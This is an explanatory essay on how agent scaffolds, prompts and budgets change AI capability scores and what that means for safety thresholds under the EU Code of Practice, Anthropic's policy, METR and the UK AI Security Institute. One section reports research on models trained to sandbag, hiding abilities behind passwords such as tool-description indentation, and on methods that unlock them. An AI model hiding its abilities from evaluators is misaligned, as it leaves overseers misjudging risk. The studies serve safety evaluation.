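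Training probably widened some of the gaps between scaffolds, but it did not create all of them. Thangarajah and colleagues argue that training creates the gaps, since the starting models vary less between scaffolds. They do vary less in percentage points, but the proportional losses show a different pattern. Qwen3-32B, before any of this training, lost almost three-quarters of its score between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, while the trained model SERA lost about half. The trained models' OpenHands scores also come from earlier reports, which may have used different settings.

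A nearly bare test can even make useful training look harmful. *CoTrace* (2026) improved a model and its scaffold together. In the nearly bare mini-SWE-agent, one round of training cut the model's score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of bug reports, from 34.7% to 24.7%. In the scaffold developed alongside it, the trained model solved 35.0%, and the number of attempts that ended without a code change fell from 155 to 64.

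Training on a variety of scaffolds may reduce the problem. The developer's report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model whose abilities transfer well between scaffolds and attributes this to its varied training data. Liu and Han's runs with this model only partly support that account, since its scaffolds tied on one set of tasks but not on another. Nex-N1 also had varied training and still lost about half its score in OpenCode. In *Harness-S* (2026), the gains from a different training method persisted in two unfamiliar scaffolds, but the scores stayed below those in the training scaffold.

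### Revealing an ability and supplying one

Suppose a model often gets long multiplications wrong but gets them right with a calculator. The calculator does the multiplying, so the new score measures whether the model can work out which numbers to multiply.

Now suppose the tester removes the calculator and asks the model to reason step by step. The score may rise again, but the request contains no arithmetic, and the model generates every intermediate result itself. A higher score would reveal an ability that the first test missed, though the request also lets the model use more computing by making its answers longer.

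Much of what a scaffold adds, such as a plan, falls between these examples. Thangarajah and colleagues ran a small Qwen coding model in Claude Code and changed only the source of the plan. The model solved 42.8% of tasks with no plan, 48.2% when it first wrote its own, and 57.8% when it followed one from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's own planning added 5.4 points, and the scaffold supplied the other 9.6 by providing a stronger model's plan.

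The researchers attribute the whole 15 points to the quality of the plan, but a plan can contain a lot of help. The planner could explore the code for up to 500 turns, so a good plan may already have identified the faulty line. Writing a plan also took extra computing, even when the model worked alone.

Training can build this kind of help into the model itself. After training on 576 successful runs by another model, each with a plan and its execution, the small model solved 52.8% of tasks in Claude Code without any plan. That was a gain of 10 points, but the gain was only 3.8 points in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode.

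### Models trained to hide an ability

With an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance which abilities a better prompt or scaffold might reveal. In 2024 Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training "password-locked" models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. The experimenters know what such a model can do, so they can check whether a method brings out those abilities.

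In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the password locks harder to notice by training two copies of Llama 3.3 70B to imitate the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Their rules required the password to raise a score by at least 10 points and to give no information about how to solve the task. Without the second rule, the password could have supplied the ability it was supposed to reveal.

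One model's password was a meaningless string, and the other's was the indentation of its tool descriptions. The second model did badly on computer-security exercises when each level was indented by the usual four spaces, and well when it was indented by two. An evaluator who happened to change the indentation would have recorded a large scaffold effect, even though the change added nothing to the model's knowledge of computer security.

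Prompting did not reliably recover the hidden abilities. Further training on a single correct example from the test did so in both models, but training on examples from other tests did not. The same one-example training also raised the scores of some models with no hidden abilities. A gain from such training is therefore poor evidence of hidden abilities, because the example may have taught the model something. Taylor and colleagues also caution that a lock installed by training may be easier to undo than underperformance that results from a model's own reasoning.

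Other researchers have changed the internal activity of a locked model as it runs, without retraining it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that, on eleven locked models, this worked as well as further training. Random changes recovered almost nothing, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance would have worked. On locked models from another team, the method recovered 94% and 99% of the hidden performance in two cases but only 44% in a third. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) reports full recovery in three models, even with internal activity taken from a wrong password.

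These results matter even if ordinary models aren't hiding anything. A model can fully have an ability that a nearly bare test and many alternative prompts fail to reveal.

### Changing one part: plans and completion checks

An evaluator can also keep the scaffold and change one part of it, with a suitable control. Adding a plan to a prompt adds information but also makes the prompt longer. Zhang, Xu and Chen's *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (September 2026) separated these effects in a study of simulated customer service for a shop. Some runs received a handwritten plan for the task. Others received the same number of randomly shuffled words from the shop's policy, in the same place in the prompt.

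Across 265 matched pairs from four models and 23 tasks, the real plan raised the success rate by 7.2 points more than the shuffled words did. Adding the shuffled words made little difference compared with adding no text. The benefit of the real plan was about 13 points on the tasks that needed more actions and 2 points on the rest.

This is modest evidence. The published 90% interval runs from 1.2 to 13.4 points, but a 95% interval of the same shape would reach zero. Two of the models gained about 13 points each, while a third, Kimi, lost about one. There is also no record of what whoever wrote the plans had seen, and if that included the expected actions, the plans revealed part of the answer. Because the control text was nonsense, the comparison can't separate the benefit of the facts in a plan from the benefit of having any readable outline.

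Qwen Turbo did at least as well with a plan it wrote itself as with the handwritten one, which suggests that planning revealed an ability it already had. The other three models did no better with their own plans, and mostly somewhat worse.

The study also tested a completion check, in which the same model reads at most the last eight messages and judges whether the job is done. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). The share of runs in which the agent's wrong result was accepted fell from 57% to 21%. In a small trial with airline bookings, the check again rejected 61% of wrong results, but it also rejected 7 of 17 correct ones.

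The check runs after the grader has fixed the result, so it cannot raise the success rate. Yet runs with the check succeeded 40.2% of the time, while runs without any added parts succeeded 37.9% of the time. An evaluator who looked only at success would have credited the check with a gain it could not have caused, and missed what it did.

### TasteVal: the same coding agent for every researcher

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) designed *TasteVal* to measure how well a model chooses experiments in AI research, separately from how well it writes code. Every participant gets the same strong agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, to program and run the experiments. The model under test describes an experiment, receives the agent's report of the result, and then chooses the next experiment. Each run has up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip.

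The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each of the eight tasks, who worked through the same coding agent. A model's score is the ratio

compute multiplier = computing the best expert needed / computing the model needed

for reaching the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Neither side could gain an advantage by being a better programmer, which makes this a much cleaner comparison than a test in which each participant also writes the code.

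Splitting the work might change the result, because the model never sees the code. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore had Opus 4.8 do both jobs as a single agent. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it used the separate coding agent. The interval for the ratio of the two multipliers runs from 0.69 to 1.67, so the comparison rules out only a large effect. Opus 4.8 was also the coding agent in the main test, and a model that programs much worse would presumably gain far more from the split. For the same reason, Jaffe and Sherburn define the multiplier only relative to this coding agent, these tasks, this budget and these experts.

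The model choosing the experiments still had a scaffold of its own. When the researchers changed that scaffold to make Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while an experiment ran, up to a set number of tokens, the model's multiplier rose by 38%, though the interval is wide enough to include no effect. On four tasks they also withheld the scoring program, which researchers at the frontier seldom have, and Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54.

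## Safety thresholds: which system has to be measured

Jaffe and Sherburn could define TasteVal's score relative to one coding agent and one budget, because they wanted to compare researchers under equal conditions. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release can't fix the conditions this way, since people who misuse the model will choose their own scaffold.

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can solve at least half of a set of hacking tasks. Its new model solves 35% in a plain scaffold, so the developer releases it without the extra safeguards. A few months later, the same model solves 60% in a scaffold someone else has built. The 35% score was accurate for the plain scaffold but falsely reassuring about what the model could do in the later one.

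A success is more conclusive than a failure in such a decision. An agent that breaks into a test computer without outside help shows that the system can do it. If the agent fails, the same model may still succeed with another scaffold, and nobody can test them all. A failed attack shows only that the system failed under the conditions tested, as with Guyton's failure to calcine copper in a covered pot.

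### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet them. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, says the Commission's enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, with a further year for older models.

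Signatories have to test their models with methods that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation". The Code's examples are adjusting the scaffold, tools and computing budget, improving the prompts, and training the model further. At a minimum, the testers' skill at elicitation must match that of the "misuse actors" in the scenario under study, and the tests must "match the expected use context (e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access)". That context includes any integration the company plans or is considering. It also includes integrations that others already use with similar models, if the company knows of them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model.

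The chapter applies to providers of models "and not AI systems". Under the same recital, however, assessments should cover, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system architecture, the other software around the model and the computing resources available to it. A signatory is therefore responsible for a model, but has to test it inside the systems the signatory can foresee.

Signatories must also tell the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model's capabilities, what resources the testers had, and what they assumed about the systems that others would build. They must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can easily miss a faulty scaffold. If a fault spoils one attempt in ten, the chance that none of the five samples shows it is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

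The Code doesn't require a company to bring in outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on some lightweight benchmarks, and the company must know of no difference likely to raise the risk materially. This exemption looks weak because models that tie in one scaffold can be far apart in another, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were in Starace's GAIA experiment. The Code asks for a wide margin to cover uncertainty in the comparison, but running the benchmarks in several scaffolds would be a more direct check.

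### Company frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, lists abilities that call for stronger safeguards. Its thresholds refer to "AI systems", but what has to be measured differs between thresholds, and for two of them it includes people.

| Rule | Operative words | What the evaluator has to measure |
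|---|---|---|
| EU Code, misuse | "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" | The model with the scaffold and tools such people could build |
| EU Code, ordinary use | "match the expected use context" | The model in its planned or likely products |
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | An AI system together with a novice |
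| Anthropic, novel weapons | "a well-resourced team could, using the model" | The model together with a skilled and well-funded team |
| Anthropic, automated research | "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" | Models doing the work without those people, at a competitive cost |
| Anthropic, sabotage | "extensive access to sensitive assets" | An AI system with the permissions it has in use |

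For the two weapons thresholds, testing an agent alone leaves out the human user, however elaborate the scaffold. A novice may misunderstand good advice, and an expert may help an agent that is stuck. The Code's list of evaluation methods therefore includes "human uplift studies", which measure how much a model helps people do something.

The threshold for novel weapons also has a stated baseline. It is met if a team with the model could do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of leading specialists. In a footnote, "otherwise" means, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the date keeps the baseline from shifting each year as older models become part of what everyone already has.

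The main sections of Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* set no standard for scaffolds or elicitation. Anthropic says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. An earlier version had a separate section on capability assessment, with a preliminary and a comprehensive stage. The current policy relies instead on Risk Reports every three to six months, some of which go to outside reviewers who should know how evaluations can mislead. This lets Anthropic change its methods as models change, but it gives outsiders no stated minimum for judging a particular test.

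The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's elicitation standard with how eight developers tested particular models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It records practices such as flexible token limits in cyber tests and, in some weapons tests, giving credit if any of five attempts succeeds. Both practices give a model more compute, which is only one of the things the Code names. Testing one model this way doesn't commit a company to testing its next model the same way.

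### The gap between low and high elicitation

A model's score can depend heavily on how much effort testers put into elicitation. Starace cites older scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified from a forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues (2025), which gave 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with high. The model would have crossed a 50% threshold only with high elicitation.

That 29-point gap no longer appears on this benchmark, because newer models solve nearly all of it in a nearly bare scaffold. Large gaps persist elsewhere, and in 2026 Starace found one of up to 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7. It was the largest of ten gaps, from five models at two levels of difficulty, so it suggests how much an unlucky choice of scaffold can lower a score but is a poor estimate of the usual effect.

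Starace, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 4,766 papers that evaluate language models and found that the median paper was 10.85 points behind the frontier on a capability index. This gap reflects what researchers choose to test and report, so it doesn't measure the effect of a scaffold. But it suggests that regulators who rely on published papers will tend to underestimate what current systems can do.

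Starace also describes work by Ndzomga (2026) on 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. When the scaffolds changed, the systems' ranking stayed fairly stable, but predictions of their scores got worse. The ranking may be enough for a buyer choosing a model, but a safety threshold depends on the score itself.

### METR's test of its own scaffolds

METR, a non-profit evaluation group, is known for measuring models' time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) stresses that this is not how long the model can work alone, since models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do.

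Most of METR's estimates come from two general-purpose scaffolds, and critics suspected that commercial ones would do better. To test this, METR (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe. Triframe is more elaborate than ReAct, which runs a single loop. Before each step in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. Triframe then takes the highest-rated action.

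METR made small changes to the commercial scaffolds, such as telling the agent how many tokens it had used. It then read the transcripts from tasks where those scaffolds did much worse than its own. In some, the grader had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. A language model also scanned every run for cheating, and a person reviewed the runs it flagged.

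METR estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which redraws the results at random many times and recalculates the answer each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so GPT-5 may have done somewhat worse in Codex, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The transcripts suggest why products that work well for programmers did no better here. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, though no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to a poor plan until its last step. In one task with a limited number of queries, it repeatedly used most of them in a script that did not print the results.

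METR also checked whether the token limit had held Claude Code back. Raising the limit for Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed a preliminary estimate of the time horizon. Preliminary runs suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 does better in Triframe. METR had therefore compared each commercial scaffold with whichever of its own two seemed stronger for that model, which makes the near tie for Claude Code more informative.

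This result is compatible with the large gain Opus 4.5 made on CORE-Bench when it moved from CORE-Agent to Claude Code, because CORE-Agent may have suited the model badly. METR's experiment makes it less likely that commercial scaffolds in general perform far better than a simple loop that works.

For a safety decision, an evaluator needs to know how large a difference the test could have missed, not just that it found no significant difference. METR's two percentages show how often a scaffold came out ahead, but not by how much. Its time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, about an 11-fold range. Comparing two scaffolds on the same tasks should be more precise, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, but it could still have missed a moderate advantage for either scaffold.

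The comparison is also becoming outdated. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post critical of METR's method, reported a general view that later GPT models do better in Codex than elsewhere. METR's runs with GPT-5 can't show whether that is true of later models. A reply to the same post from METR's side conceded that the time horizon of Opus 4.6 was already beyond what METR's tasks could measure accurately. Once a model solves nearly all the tasks in a test, the test can no longer detect whether a better scaffold would help.

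### The UK's protocol for elicitation experiments

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests models for dangerous abilities. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist for finding better ways to bring those abilities out. Its main steps can be put in this order:

1. Choose a baseline to compare the new method with, and settle what type of analysis the experiment will use.
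2. Run a small pilot study.
3. Allow for differences between the tasks used to develop the method and those used to test it, and make sure that no test data have leaked into development.
4. Improve the prompts and the scaffold. This includes repairing gross failures, checking that the agent uses its tools properly, and trying every prompting technique that might help.
5. Report the results in a common format, including the methods that did not work.

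A weak scaffold makes a system look less capable than it is, and the third step guards against the opposite error. A team that adjusts its scaffold until it solves 20 particular tasks, then publishes the score on those 20, will overstate what the system can do on new ones. The fifth step matters to anyone estimating how much improvement to expect, because the average published gain will be too high if researchers publish only their successes.

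The Institute also adjusts elicitation for differences in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing budget among the people who might misuse a model. One model can therefore have several relevant scores, such as one for a novice with an ordinary chatbot and another for a funded group running many agents at once. This approach is close to the Code's rule on misuse actors and makes that rule easier to apply.

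The checklist can't guarantee that a team has found the best scaffold. The Institute describes elicitation as partly a craft and treats the more intuitive parts of its guidance as evolving norms. Effort also varies with the time available. Starace reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original study of time horizons and tuned them less for the others. METR treats the resulting figures as reasonable lower bounds.

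### Developer and deployer

Those who want evaluators to measure the strongest whole system argue that users will build it anyway. For example, an outside researcher found that Opus 4.5 did much better on CORE-Bench in Claude Code. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have brought out hidden abilities in models "sometimes long after initial release". An attacker also needs only one scaffold that works, so an average over several scaffolds would understate the danger.

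The opposing argument is that this demand is endless. Ten scaffolds, ten sets of tools and ten computing budgets already combine into a thousand systems for each model, and next year's scaffolds can't be tested yet. The developer may also know little about what its customers build. On this view, the developer should test the model in a reasonable range of systems, and deployers (companies that build products on the model) should be responsible for whatever they add.

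Suppose a developer tests a model with a command line, and a security firm then builds a product that adds a large library of working attacks. If the product can break into systems that the model alone could not, the ability may have come mostly from the library. One way to find out is to run the product with an older model that anyone can download. If the older model does almost as well, restricting the new one would prevent little harm. If the older model fails, the new one contributes to the ability, and the developer needs to know that.

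Responsibility for testing can be shared with this firm, which is identifiable and has customers and a reason to test its product, but not with criminals, who won't evaluate their scaffolds or report the results. Someone else has to test the kinds of scaffolds criminals might use. The developer is best placed to do this because it can test a version of the model with few safeguards, as the Code expects, while most deployers never get access to one.

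The Code puts nearly all of its duties on the developer. The chairs who led its drafting say, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the chapter. The Code treats deployers mostly as partners. Signatories recognise the importance of cooperating with deployers and have to tell them how to report serious incidents. Signatories also keep a description of how the model fits into AI systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". This gives developers a poor incentive, because the less they know about their customers, the less they have to describe. The European Commission says its thinking on how to regulate AI agents is still preliminary.

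The most workable way to divide responsibility would be by who can discover a problem and who can act on it. Developers would be responsible for misuse and for widely used scaffolds, and deployers for the tools, data and permissions they add. Deployers would also have to tell the developer when their system does something that its published tests suggest it can't. This would still leave a gap when someone publishes a free scaffold that improves many models, because the scaffold's author may have no contract with any of the models' developers.

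### What a safety margin would rest on

If nobody can test later scaffolds, a developer can require a model to stay well below the threshold. The Code requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and this margin must account for "capability improvements after the time of assessment" and possible "under-elicitation of model evaluations". The Code does not specify how large the margin should be. A sample framework based on the Code (METR, 2025) likewise calls for "appropriate safety margins".

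Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to justify a numerical buffer. Its first policy mentioned a "6x scaling buffer". In an October 2024 review, still published in Anthropic (2026), the company said it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer. It could not confidently predict the buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Some of its evaluations had also left out basic methods, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low and began to track such gaps.

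Evidence for a margin would have to come from testing old models in new scaffolds. An evaluator could record a model's score at release, then test the same model a year later in the best scaffold available, with the same tasks, grader and computing budget. The difference between the two scores is the margin that would have been needed at release. Repeating this for many models would show how large such gains usually are and how large they can be.

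The number of models matters a great deal. Suppose an evaluator has *n* past gains and sets the margin equal to the largest. If the next model is no different in kind from the earlier ones, and exact ties are negligible, then

chance that the next gain exceeds the margin = 1 / (*n* + 1).

With two past cases, the margin would be too small one time in three. Reducing that chance to one in twenty takes 19 cases. These figures hold only if new models resemble old ones, which is doubtful when developers keep changing how they train models to use scaffolds.

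The evidence is limited and mixed. Later releases of Qwen Code did not help a fixed model, while switching to a different scaffold helped Opus 4.5 greatly on CORE-Bench. A useful record would therefore follow the best scaffold at each date rather than successive versions of one program. Even this record would miss any ability that nobody had yet found a way to bring out.

The evaluator then has to choose a scale for the gain, such as percentage points or odds. In Starace's largest gain, Opus 4.7 rose from 55.8% to 83.7%. Suppose a new model scores 5% on a dangerous task and the threshold is 25%. Adding the same 28 points gives 33%, which is over the threshold. But the gain also multiplied the odds of success by about four, and doing that to 5% gives about 18%, which is under it. The evaluator therefore needs data from models that started near 5% to justify the choice of scale.

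If the developer keeps testing, the margin has to cover only the scaffolds that could appear before the next test. The Code requires an updated report when added tools, more computing or new integrations materially undermine the case that a model is safe. For a company's most capable models, it generally requires an update every six months unless nothing relevant has changed. The Code also suggests watching public leaderboards, which may show that someone has used up much of the margin sooner than expected.

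This works only if the developer can still act on what it learns. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards or withdraw the model. If it has published the model's parameters, it can't recall downloaded copies, so its margin has to cover every scaffold anyone will ever build for them.
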